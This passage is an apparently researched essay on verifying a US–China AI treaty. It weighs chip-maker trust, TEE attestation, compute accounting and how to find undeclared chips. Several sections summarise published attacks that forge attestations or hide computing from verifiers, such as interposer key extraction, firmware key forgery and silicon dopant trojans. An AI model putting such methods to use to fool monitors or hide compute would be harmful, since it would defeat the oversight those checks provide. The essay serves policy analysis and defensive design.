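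A deal is possible even if leaders have to depend on experts. They already rely on specialists when they trust encryption to protect military messages. Under a treaty, each government could use its own specialists, who would find little to disagree about in a glass fibre splitter. The specialists could also start work before any treaty exists. Daley points to an international group of scientists that spent two decades testing methods later adopted for the nuclear test ban treaty, though he thinks AI can't wait that long. In *Who Watches?*, a short study from a 2026 research sprint, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find that inspections between adversaries rely disproportionately on institutional bodies, and conclude that an institution's credibility matters.

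This reply works better for simple devices than for complicated software. zkLLM's public code, for example, accepted an altered model, and an adviser could reasonably ask how many similar mistakes have gone unnoticed.

Experts also can't decide how much risk a government should take. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments.

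### Attacks that nobody has found yet

Testing can show that a device resists the attacks the testers tried. But the prover also has to worry about attacks that only its rival knows, and the rival has a strong reason to keep those secret.

Such flaws can survive for decades. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Reviewers had checked only about 198 of them by hand. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. A government with a similar model might keep its findings secret.

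Small risks in each part of a monitoring system add up. If a system has 20 parts, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that only the rival knows, the chance that at least one part does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, which is part of the sceptics' point. Some mistakes are also permanent. A developer can't take back stolen weights, and Cankaya and colleagues note that engineers can't patch some kinds of chip sabotage once the chip is installed.

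However, the same argument applies to every computer the prover already uses. Its AI companies keep their weights on machines that foreign hackers may already be attacking, so the strength of the objection depends on how much risk the monitoring adds.

Designers can also cap how much data leaves an auditing environment, which limits the damage from a flaw they haven't found. Suppose the environment sends out 10,000 verdicts a year, each 256 bits long, and a hidden flaw lets the verifier use every bit to steal data. The verifier could steal 320 kilobytes a year, and at that rate would need about 2.5 million years to copy the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B.

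The calculation assumes that data has no other way out of the room, but an unknown attack might open one. And 320 kilobytes is enough to describe a new training method. Designers can therefore give a good answer to the fear of losing weights this way, but a much weaker one to the fear of losing ideas. Because they can't guarantee that no secrets will leak, a state that demands certainty will always have grounds to refuse.

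### Foreign equipment and people

A government may be willing to share the data a treaty requires and still not want a rival's engineers in its data centres. It has good reason to be suspicious, since according to Vaynman, American and Soviet arms inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, and both sides quietly accepted this.

None of the main proposals avoids the problem entirely. Even the zero-knowledge protocol needs a tap on the network, and the others need people to inspect or guard the site. Cryptography can lower r on the scale above, but it does much less to lower F.

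Practical arrangements can lower F. States could use fixed devices instead of visiting inspectors. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is easier for new data centres than for existing ones that do both civilian and military work.

States could also send inspectors from a neutral organisation, who could look at everything and report only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would solve the problem in principle, but the host may fear that its rival has recruited some of the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspection team in Iraq.

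### Secrecy as a pretext

A state that doesn't want limits can say it is worried about revealing secrets. This sounds better than admitting it wants to win, and outsiders have trouble disproving the claim.

The leading state has the clearest reason not to want limits. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible and deny the technology to China. They think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the US think tank where Dodge works, claims more broadly that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

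Dodge and Hochberg mention secrecy in only one sentence, where they claim that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. They don't discuss cryptographic proofs, TEEs or network taps. Most of their case would stand even if those tools worked perfectly, because they don't want the United States to accept any limits. Vice President Vance's doubt about a pause didn't depend on secrecy either, since he worried that China would carry on.

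Their claim about China's intentions is harder to assess. They base it on China's record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet breaches of arms treaties, and they quote no Chinese official saying anything similar about AI. A speaker in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes years of quiet talks in which many experts on both sides shared similar concerns about where AI is heading. That is some evidence of real interest in managing the risks, though the experts don't decide what their governments will sign.

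A deal could be possible even if China expects an advantage. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), describes how the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as stability when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A more serious obstacle is that the leading state may think it doesn't need a deal. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong export controls and well-protected weights might let the United States control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while. Daley adds that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to join even a system that only warned each side of the other's large training runs.

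Supporters of verification can reply that a working tool would expose secrecy as a pretext. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets. If he is right, a rival could offer the reluctant state a tool to test in its own laboratories, on data that doesn't matter. A state that still refused would have to give another reason. Such tests could also help a government deal with objections from its own officials. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders accepted missile inspections after concluding that their military was mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

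But the reply only partly succeeds. A state that wants an excuse can always cite the possibility of undiscovered attacks. Exposing the excuse may not change anything, since the state could admit that it doesn't want limits. Other governments might also prefer not to confront it. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront opponents even when they break treaties.

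A tool could still become useful if the state later changes its mind. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control between adversaries possible. Tools that take years to develop would need to be ready by then.

### How a state would behave under each objection

A state's public statements may not reveal why it is refusing, but its conduct in negotiations can offer clues.

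| Real objection | What could answer it | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The method reveals too much | A less revealing method | Says which data worries it and accepts a version that protects them |
| Its experts can't check the equipment | Simpler devices and joint tests | Asks for designs and samples to take apart |
| There may be unknown attacks | Strict limits on what can leave the site, though some risk remains | Starts with less valuable models and expands slowly |
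| It doesn't want foreigners on site | Fixed devices, neutral inspectors and separate sites | Offers data freely but argues about access to buildings |
| It doesn't want limits | A change in its interests | Rejects every version and won't say what it would accept |

Technology can help most with the objection to revealing data. It can also give experts simpler equipment to check, and it can reduce the fear of unknown attacks but not end it. The objection to admitting foreigners depends mainly on how the states arrange access, and technology can't resolve the objections of a state that doesn't want limits.

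A state could show good faith by saying in advance what would satisfy it and by paying for joint tests. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But taking part would require little of a state, so one that only wanted to delay could join the tests for years and never accept the results.

These clues are easy to misread, and the United States misread them in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although some intelligence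 analysts suggested that he might also fear for his regime's security.

Almost all the obstruction was at sites tied to Saddam's personal security, such as his palaces. This fits his fear of a coup, but the palaces were also large enough to hide a weapons programme. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would face the same ambiguity if a state opened its commercial data centres but kept its military ones closed. The state might only be protecting military secrets, but the closed centres would also be a good place to hide a forbidden training run.

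## Whether a rival state can trust the chip's maker

Suppose China and the United States both want an agreement and decide to verify it with attested logs. The chip signs each report, and the verifier accepts the signature because the chip's maker has certified the key. The most important makers today are Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American. Gloria Z, whose case for TEEs is otherwise hopeful, calls this root of trust her biggest open question.

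### How a maker could sign a false report

A report is only a signed message, so it doesn't prove that a chip was involved. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle produce a valid report about any software without the chip.

In the example of the American company that promised to run only approved models in Texas, the chip's maker could create a new key on an ordinary computer and certify that it belongs to a genuine chip. The maker could then use that key to sign a report containing the measurement the Chinese verifier expects. The certificates, measurement and signature would all pass the verifier's checks, whatever the servers were running.

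The maker may be able to forge a chip's report without issuing a new certificate. Ao Sakurai of Acompany, a Japanese confidential-computing firm, writes in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that the maker knows either the chip's signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A verifier could keep a list of certificates and become suspicious if a second one appeared for the same chip, but this would not detect a false report signed with the original key.

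No public evidence suggests that any of the three companies has done this, but a government might force them to. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, suggests that the US government could use a national security letter, a demand for records that the recipient has to keep secret. The essay describes its argument about chip keys as speculative. These letters cover records such as subscriber and billing information, so one probably couldn't be used to obtain a signing key. But a government has other legal powers, and a company might cooperate voluntarily. American officials make a similar argument about Huawei, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

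Companies have a strong reason to refuse. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business. That should reassure a bank that rents a confidential machine, but it is less reassuring to a rival state, because a government might willingly sacrifice a company's reputation if it expected a decisive lead in AI in return.

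### Whose chips, and in whose data centre

The danger depends on who made the chips and who runs them.

| Chips | Prover | Verifier | What the verifier fears | What the prover fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's, in Texas | United States | China | False reports certified by an American company | Little from its own supplier |
| Nvidia's, in Guizhou | China | United States | Keys that the operator has extracted from the chips | A hidden way to read its data or switch off its chips |
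| Huawei's, in Guizhou | China | United States | False reports certified by a Chinese company | Little from its own supplier |

When the prover and the chip's maker answer to the same government, an attestation is little more than a promise from the state under inspection. The cryptography still protects against a dishonest employee or a company that cheats without its government's knowledge, but not against the government itself.

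If the chips in Guizhou were Nvidia's, the United States would have good reason to believe the certificates, but China would have to run its most valuable models on chips designed by its rival's leading supplier. Washington would also have to worry about Chinese engineers tampering with chips in their own building, and recent research suggests that they could do a great deal.

### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

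In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacks exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. Sakurai explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, as long as the key stays the same. An observer can't simply decrypt this text but can learn to recognise values that recur.

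An older version of Intel's SGX for personal computers changed the encryption every time it wrote to memory. Intel dropped this feature on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the attack by the team that developed it.

| Attack | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
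|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's third-generation Xeon | A key for signing false SGX reports | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel's third-generation Xeon | The ability to read and change SGX-protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 | Intel keys for signing false reports; a program's secret key on AMD | Under $1,000 |

These results make it harder for people who rely on TEEs to argue that physical attacks need a specialist laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment and say that a hobbyist could now build it from second-hand parts. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the Battering RAM team work, says that limited physical access to the motherboard is enough for an attack.

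TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for a treaty. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines with up-to-date security, then used them to sign reports for software running without any protection. According to the essay on physical integrity, Intel's verification software gave its highest trust rating to a report with nonsensical measurements. On AMD's chips, Chuang's team extracted a key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes the program's secrets but doesn't by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestations.

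The team got around the Nvidia chip's protection without breaking the chip itself. Once they could forge Intel's reports, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads unprotected and still pass the check. A verifier therefore can't treat an AI chip's attestation as independent of the processor beside it. Some proposals for verifying AI assume this problem won't arise. *PAL*M*, the system for attesting training data, relies on Nvidia's hardware being trustworthy and treats physical attacks, including swapped GPUs, as out of scope.

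The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but about fifteen according to the essay. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which would be hard for a thief but easy for a state attacking machines in its own data centre.

### Why the vendors exclude physical access

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but say they never promised to stop such attacks. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. Newer Xeon chips have an optional mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter memory, but not against TEE.fail, which only reads it. Intel's *TEE.fail*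 (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fixes.

Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. Sakurai thinks that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

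Vendors sometimes fix a physical flaw even though they don't have to. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that in December 2025 the company released updates for several server processors against an attack that needs physical access. AMD called the updates an extra layer of defence for something outside its guarantees, but a treaty partner would want a firmer commitment.

The exclusion makes sense for the customers these chips were designed for. A hospital that rents a machine from Google mainly fears hackers, other customers and curious administrators. It can count on guards, cameras and biometric locks to keep strangers away from the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, describes the odd result that the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to tamper with the running chips. Few customers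 would accept slower chips or smaller protected memory to guard against Google's technicians.

A treaty can't assume that the data centre's operator will protect the chips from tampering, because the operator belongs to the state being inspected. If China operates the data centre, Chinese guards will keep American attackers out but let Chinese engineers work on the chips for as long as they need. Gloria Z considers physically extracting the chips' cryptographic keys a relatively easy option for a state under inspection. She also doubts that commercial demand will solve the problem, since a company gains little by making its product withstand extreme adversaries.

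Seals, cameras and resident inspectors could make such an attack much riskier. But they would have to cover every server continuously, since fifteen minutes may be enough. They would also have to start early, because a state could extract the keys before the inspectors arrived and use them later. Resetting the chips' identities while both sides watch would help. According to the essay, a factory reset on Intel's processors creates a new identifier, so a verifier that accepts only newly registered machines would reject reports signed under the old one.

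### Attacks that need no physical access

Two attacks published in 2026 are harder for vendors to dismiss, because they use only software and are of a kind AMD promised to prevent. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of its chips with SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for whole virtual machines. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and could then forge a valid report for any firmware version.

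AMD had designed those keys to prevent exactly this. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v is

s(v) = H^(255 − v)(root)

Here root is the secret stored in the chip, and H^(n) means applying a hash function n times. Version 10's secret is the root hashed 245 times, and version 11's is the root hashed 244 times. An attacker who breaks version 10 can't work out version 11's secret, because that would mean reversing a hash, but an attacker who has the root can calculate every version's secret. Trask and colleagues' assumption that the signature proves the firmware version therefore doesn't hold for a Milan chip attacked in this way.

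Shen and Qin work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They told AMD about both of the flaws they used, and AMD acknowledged the first and issued a security notice. They also point out that AMD doesn't publish how it protects the root secret, so outsiders have to reconstruct the mechanism before they can test it.

The other attack, Fabricked, also affects AMD's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious host read the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports. The researchers attacked through the motherboard's start-up software, which AMD's security model already treats as untrusted because cloud companies control it.

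Software flaws can often be repaired, and Gloria Z thinks years of testing and more open designs can fix most of the known security problems. But she doesn't include the makers' control of the keys among the problems with a known solution.

### Changes hidden in the silicon

A maker might also alter the chip itself. Governments can test whether a chip gives correct answers, but a chip with a back door can behave normally until it receives a particular input. They can also photograph a chip's wiring under a microscope and compare the pictures with the design. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described a change that such pictures would not reveal.

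Transistors work because manufacturers add tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Becker's team showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors can permanently fix their output at one value without changing the chip's wires or visible layers. They applied this to the published design of Intel's random number generator, without altering any real Intel chips. The generator's output should have 128 unpredictable bits, but their version could have as few as 32 and still pass the tests meant to check it.

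A generator like this could make attestation untrustworthy. If a chip used it to create a signing key with only 32 unpredictable bits, there would be 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible keys. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in about 72 minutes. Anyone who knew about the change could find the key and sign false reports, while everyone else would think the key was sound.

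A year later, other researchers showed that such changes are visible under an electron microscope after all. Inspectors have to take the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it, and they need a trustworthy design to compare it with. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so a full comparison would be an enormous job even if Nvidia handed over its design.

If the factory altered the masks, the stencils it uses to pattern the silicon, every chip has the change and dismantling one could reveal it. If the factory altered only some chips, inspectors would have to sample, which helps a verifier worried about false reports more than a prover worried about theft. A cheater who wanted to cover up a large training run with false reports would need many altered chips, and if 1% were altered, destroying 300 chips for inspection would very probably expose one. But stealing a model might take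 only a handful. If 10 chips among 100,000 were altered, the same 300 tests would find one only about 3% of the time.

### The dispute over the H20

Suspicion of chip makers has already affected relations between China and the United States. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no technical evidence.

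Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reports that the company's security chief, David Reber, also rejected tracking functions and remote "kill switches" in a blog post. He argued that attackers would try to take control of these features, and compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project that tried to build official access into encryption and failed because of security flaws.

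The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. The check could measure how quickly a chip answers a signal, without reading the owner's data. But Chinese officials can't easily confirm that the feature does nothing else. Because the US government would order the feature and China would only find out about it, China could reasonably ask what else the US had ordered.

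The accusation may also have been convenient for Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. According to press reports from late 2025, the authorities told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. It is therefore unclear from the dispute how much China really fears the H20. But the dispute does show that a government can object to an American chip on security grounds without evidence, and that the maker's denial doesn't settle the matter.

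Mint's *‘Pillow talk’ espionage* reports that American officials have accused a former executive at an Nvidia customer of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the accusation, and nobody has publicly proved it.

As China installs more of its own chips, Nvidia's attestations will cover less of the country's computing. For the rest, the United States would have to rely on Huawei's certificates. It banned new Huawei telecoms equipment in 2022 as a threat to national security, so it seems unlikely to accept Huawei's word about a secret training run.

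### Open designs

Publishing the design of the security components would let each government's engineers study the same plans. OpenTitan, started by Google and partners, is an open design for a small security chip. Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is an open security block that fits inside a larger processor. Gloria Z notes that open security designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, and says they made her less pessimistic.

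So some of this technology is ready, but it covers only a small part of the problem. An open security block can measure software correctly while the design of the rest of the AI chip, which holds the model's weights, stays secret. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, although inspectors can dismantle a chip and compare it with the design. A government could send auditors to the factory, but Gloria Z points out that everyone else would then have to trust the auditors.

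Open designs would be most useful if both countries built them. The United States and China could each manufacture the same small security chip at home, and neither would need access to the other's factory. But if only the Chinese-made chip is in the Chinese data centre, the American verifier still relies on its rival's hardware. So both chips would have to be in the same server and sign every report.

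### Purpose-built hardware

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025. A FlexHEG would add a separate processor to an AI chip, with a design that all parties could audit. This processor would monitor how the AI chip is used and enforce agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both against physical tampering, which ordinary TEEs for servers don't attempt. The rules would be software, so governments could change them together without replacing the chips.

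FlexHEGs address the two main weaknesses of commercial TEEs, secret designs and physical access, but nobody produces them on a large scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect special verification chips to take six to ten years, which would mean between 2032 and 2036. They favour a competing method, which gives them some reason to be pessimistic, but new chips usually take years, and rival governments would have to approve each stage.

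Even then, both sides would need to be sure that the enclosure resists attacks by a state, and that the monitoring processor detects everything the AI chip does. A hidden connection inside the AI chip could bypass the processor. Countries would also own millions of older chips without the enclosure, and an agreement would have to provide for removing those chips or monitoring them in some other way.

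### Keys from more than one party

Governments could reduce the maker's power sooner by requiring more than one signature. Gloria Z mentions dispersing trust in this way. In the simplest version, an American company certifies one key in the chip, a Chinese agency certifies another, and a report is valid only if both keys have signed it. Neither side could then fake a chip on its own. The underlying cryptography is old and takes little computation.

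Sakurai has built a similar system, TEE Anchor, for a different purpose. The organisation that owns a server issues its own certificate for the chip's unique number, and a verifier checks this as well as the maker's certificate. This prevents an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a well-guarded data centre. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's processors. Intel has developed a similar feature, but only for its own chips.

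In a treaty, the verifier could issue such certificates after registering every server. An operator could then no longer pass off reports from unregistered machines as coming from registered ones. But Sakurai's design does not cover attackers with physical access to the registered machines, and under a treaty the prover always has that access. A chipmaker that knows the original signing key could still sign a false report under a registered machine's number.

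A second key helps only if it is secret. An American maker that designed the circuit holding the Chinese key might have included a way to read it, and an interposer might reveal both keys to the same attacker. Separate chips from separate makers would be better at preventing false reports, but they would not stop theft of the model, because it would still have to run on an AI chip whose maker could have hidden a leak in it.

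### Chips identified by their physical traits

A chip can also be recognised without a stored key. No two chips are identical, and small differences in their silicon affect properties such as circuit speed. A physically unclonable function is a circuit designed to turn these differences into a secret that the maker did not choose. Gloria Z thinks a method like this might reduce the need to trust whoever supplies the keys.

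In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel apply the idea to whole GPUs. They worry that an owner could extract the key used in a location check and make a smuggled chip appear to be where it should be. Their prototype recognises the GPU from its physical characteristics instead of a key. In small-scale tests, it re-identified up to 100% of the chips.

That is encouraging for a prototype, but a verifier would need the method to work on hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips. At that scale, even one mistake in 10,000 would mean dozens of false alarms. The method would also have to keep working as chips age and heat up, and resist a state that tries to imitate a fingerprint it has recorded. Inspectors would need access at the start to measure each chip before the operator could swap it.

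Fingerprinting is the remedy that depends least on the maker, and it works on existing chips. It could help a verifier inventory a rival's chips, including Huawei's, without accepting the rival's certificates. But a fingerprint only identifies the chip, so the verifier would still need other evidence of what the chip had computed.

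## Whether all computing can be accounted for without opening the site

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a declared training run obeyed the rules, but it cannot rule out undeclared runs. For example, the running total in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proofs counts only operations in the declared run.

Completeness, or assurance that nothing significant went undeclared, can fail in two ways. A declared data centre may have spare capacity because some chips sit idle or finish their declared jobs early. The prover may also own chips it never declared, in a secret facility or a locked room of a known one. Baker and colleagues separate these gaps because they need different evidence. Even perfect records of the declared chips don't reveal undeclared ones, and a count of chips doesn't show what they computed. A state could also split a violation between the two gaps to keep each part small.

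### What one percent can do

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the verifier can account for 99% of their work. The other 1% equals the work of 100 GPUs. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they could perform

100 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23

operations, or about 10^24. This assumes peak speed. At 40% of peak, which is more realistic for training, reaching 10^24 would take about 290 days.

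A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is roughly the size of a run using the missing 1%. Frontier runs are much larger. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, about 40 times the treaty's limit, and outside estimates put several later runs above 10^26. A run hidden in the missing 1% would therefore break the treaty but would not produce anything close to a leading model.

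The same percentage becomes more dangerous as the prover buys more chips. One percent of a million GPUs is 10,000, enough for almost 10^26 operations in 100 days. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement to limit computing could hold back a given capability indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to prepare defences.

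### Matching declared work to capacity

The most direct check for spare capacity is compute accounting, which compares the declared jobs with the time the chips were running. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the calculation is

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Over 100 days, the 10,000 GPUs run for 24 million chip-hours. Suppose the prover declares jobs totalling 3.46 × 10^25 operations, and the verifier believes that such jobs run at 40% of peak. The declared jobs would then account for all 24 million chip-hours. But if the prover's engineers had secretly reached 42%, they would have freed about 1.1 million chip-hours, equivalent to 480 GPUs running for the whole period. At the same utilisation, an error of two percentage points could therefore hide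 a run of about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, well above the draft treaty's limit.

Nobody can currently predict utilisation that precisely for every job. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A verifier that assumed a high figure to be safe would accuse honest operators. If it assumed 50% in this example, an honest prover running at 40% would appear to be hiding a fifth of its capacity. The verifier could offer technical help to slower operators, though this would mean improving a rival's software.

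The verifier also has to check that the declared work was actually done. Cankaya's exact reruns can confirm that a job produces the recorded result, but a prover might claim to have run the same job more often than it did. The verifier would have to look for duplicates and ask why the prover hadn't saved the first result. A data centre can also use the same GPUs for scientific work, such as weather forecasts or physics, which needs its own checks. For a simulation, the verifier could rerun the steps between two saved states, or the parties could agree to move such work to ordinary processors.

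### Reading power and utilisation

The verifier can make a second estimate of how much the chips computed by metering the energy they used and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But this efficiency depends on the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, its computing speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, an ordinary variation as large as the whole gap in the example.

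Readings may be better at showing what kind of job is running. The backward pass in training takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training uses power and memory in a different pattern from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognise such patterns from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

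This method appeals to a secretive prover because the readings contain no weights, code or training data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chips. WAVE, a more detailed monitoring system, adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a job's running time.

But the errors are still large for complete accounting. The classifier mistook about 3% of other jobs for training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs doing only inference would produce about 300 false alarms, three times the 100 GPUs in the missing 1%. Repeated readings might remove some of these, but not those from jobs that always look like training. The tests also used at most eight GPUs at a time. Where an agreement permits some training, knowing that a chip is training doesn't show whether the model is forbidden.

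The operator must also be unable to falsify the readings. For cases where the operator is the suspected cheat, Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware in the chip protects the readings, which brings back the problem of trusting the chip's maker. A verifier could install its own power meters instead. The researchers similarly checked one desktop computer's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. Under a treaty, however, a rival's meter would have to sit inside the data centre.

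### Leaving no room for a hidden job

A verifier could also try to occupy the spare capacity. In one proposal, it fills the memory that a declared job leaves free with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces at unpredictable times. If the chip has deleted a tenth of the data to make room for something else, 50 requests have a 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%, chance of revealing the deletion.

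The test works because training needs a lot of memory. By common rules of thumb, a training run of 10^24 operations is the right size for a model with about 90 billion weights, and training it takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight. That comes to about 1.5 terabytes, or 15 gigabytes on each of 100 GPUs. If the verifier's data left less than 15 gigabytes free on each GPU, the run wouldn't fit.

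The prover must answer memory challenges quickly, since otherwise it could keep the random data on another machine and fetch it when asked. The data would also take up memory that the prover might want for legitimate work, such as inference, which needs more memory when users send longer texts. Baker and colleagues suggest only that network taps may be able to issue these challenges if they can also send data into the cluster. The prover would then have good reason to worry about what else the taps might send. Cankaya's design includes memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence.

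Processing time can serve the same purpose as memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes puzzles that measure how heavily a GPU is being used. The chip multiplies matrices, and the verifier checks the result with Freivalds' test, which rounding made unsuitable for proving training steps. Here the verifier can accept small differences because it only needs to know whether the chip did the work. A chip that is busy with a hidden job should take longer to answer. But the owner's own work has to wait while the chip solves a puzzle, so frequent tests on every chip would use up a lot of computing time.

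Restricting the cables might be simpler. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The outside connections could carry the text of prompts and answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together, so it would be very hard to combine thousands of chips for a frontier run. The verifier would need to inspect and monitor the wiring, but not to see any code. These restrictions wouldn't enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, because a single group of 128 chips could reach that in about 90 days at peak speed.

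### Chips that nobody declared

The second gap concerns tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, since developers can increasingly spread training over many sites, and small sites are hard to spot. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier has fewer places to watch at the start of the supply chain. The verifier would record each chip as it left the factory, then use inspections, cameras or location checks to follow it until its owner destroyed it.

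With a complete registry, the verifier can ask to see particular chips. If 10,000 of the two million registered chips are missing, about 600 random requests will include at least one of them with 95% probability. If only 100 are missing, it takes about 60,000 requests. This method can't detect unregistered chips. A secret factory could produce them, and many existing chips changed hands before anyone kept such records. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Inspectors would have to trace those chips through sales records and then find them.

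Supply-chain records can help account for computing, because a large data centre needs networking equipment, cooling systems and electrical parts as well as chips, and the suppliers keep invoices. A company that bought cooling for 50,000 chips but registered 20,000 would have to explain the difference. A government could forge its companies' documents, but it would also have to keep the forgers and the suppliers' staff quiet.

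Satellites can photograph construction sites, and infrared images can show waste heat. Large AI data centres often have their own electrical substations or stand next to power plants. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 100 GPUs in the example would use about 140 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state might build underground or underwater, but they note that few companies know how to build an underwater data centre and that those companies' employees could reveal the project.

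Human sources may be able to find what satellites miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office controlled by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a longer visit wouldn't identify an informant. The verifier could show employees the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and ask whether they are true.

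A state determined to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Such a team would be easier to assemble if AI systems took over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say it is unclear how reliable human sources would be.

### How six layers would fit together

No single method can be trusted to close both gaps, so Baker and colleagues combine methods into six layers. Each is meant to verify an agreement by itself if the others fail. All six also check declared work, but the table shows only how they would be used to look for undeclared computing.

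| Layer | Spare capacity at declared sites | Undeclared chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a record of every job | Chips stop working without regular permission | Needs more secure chips |
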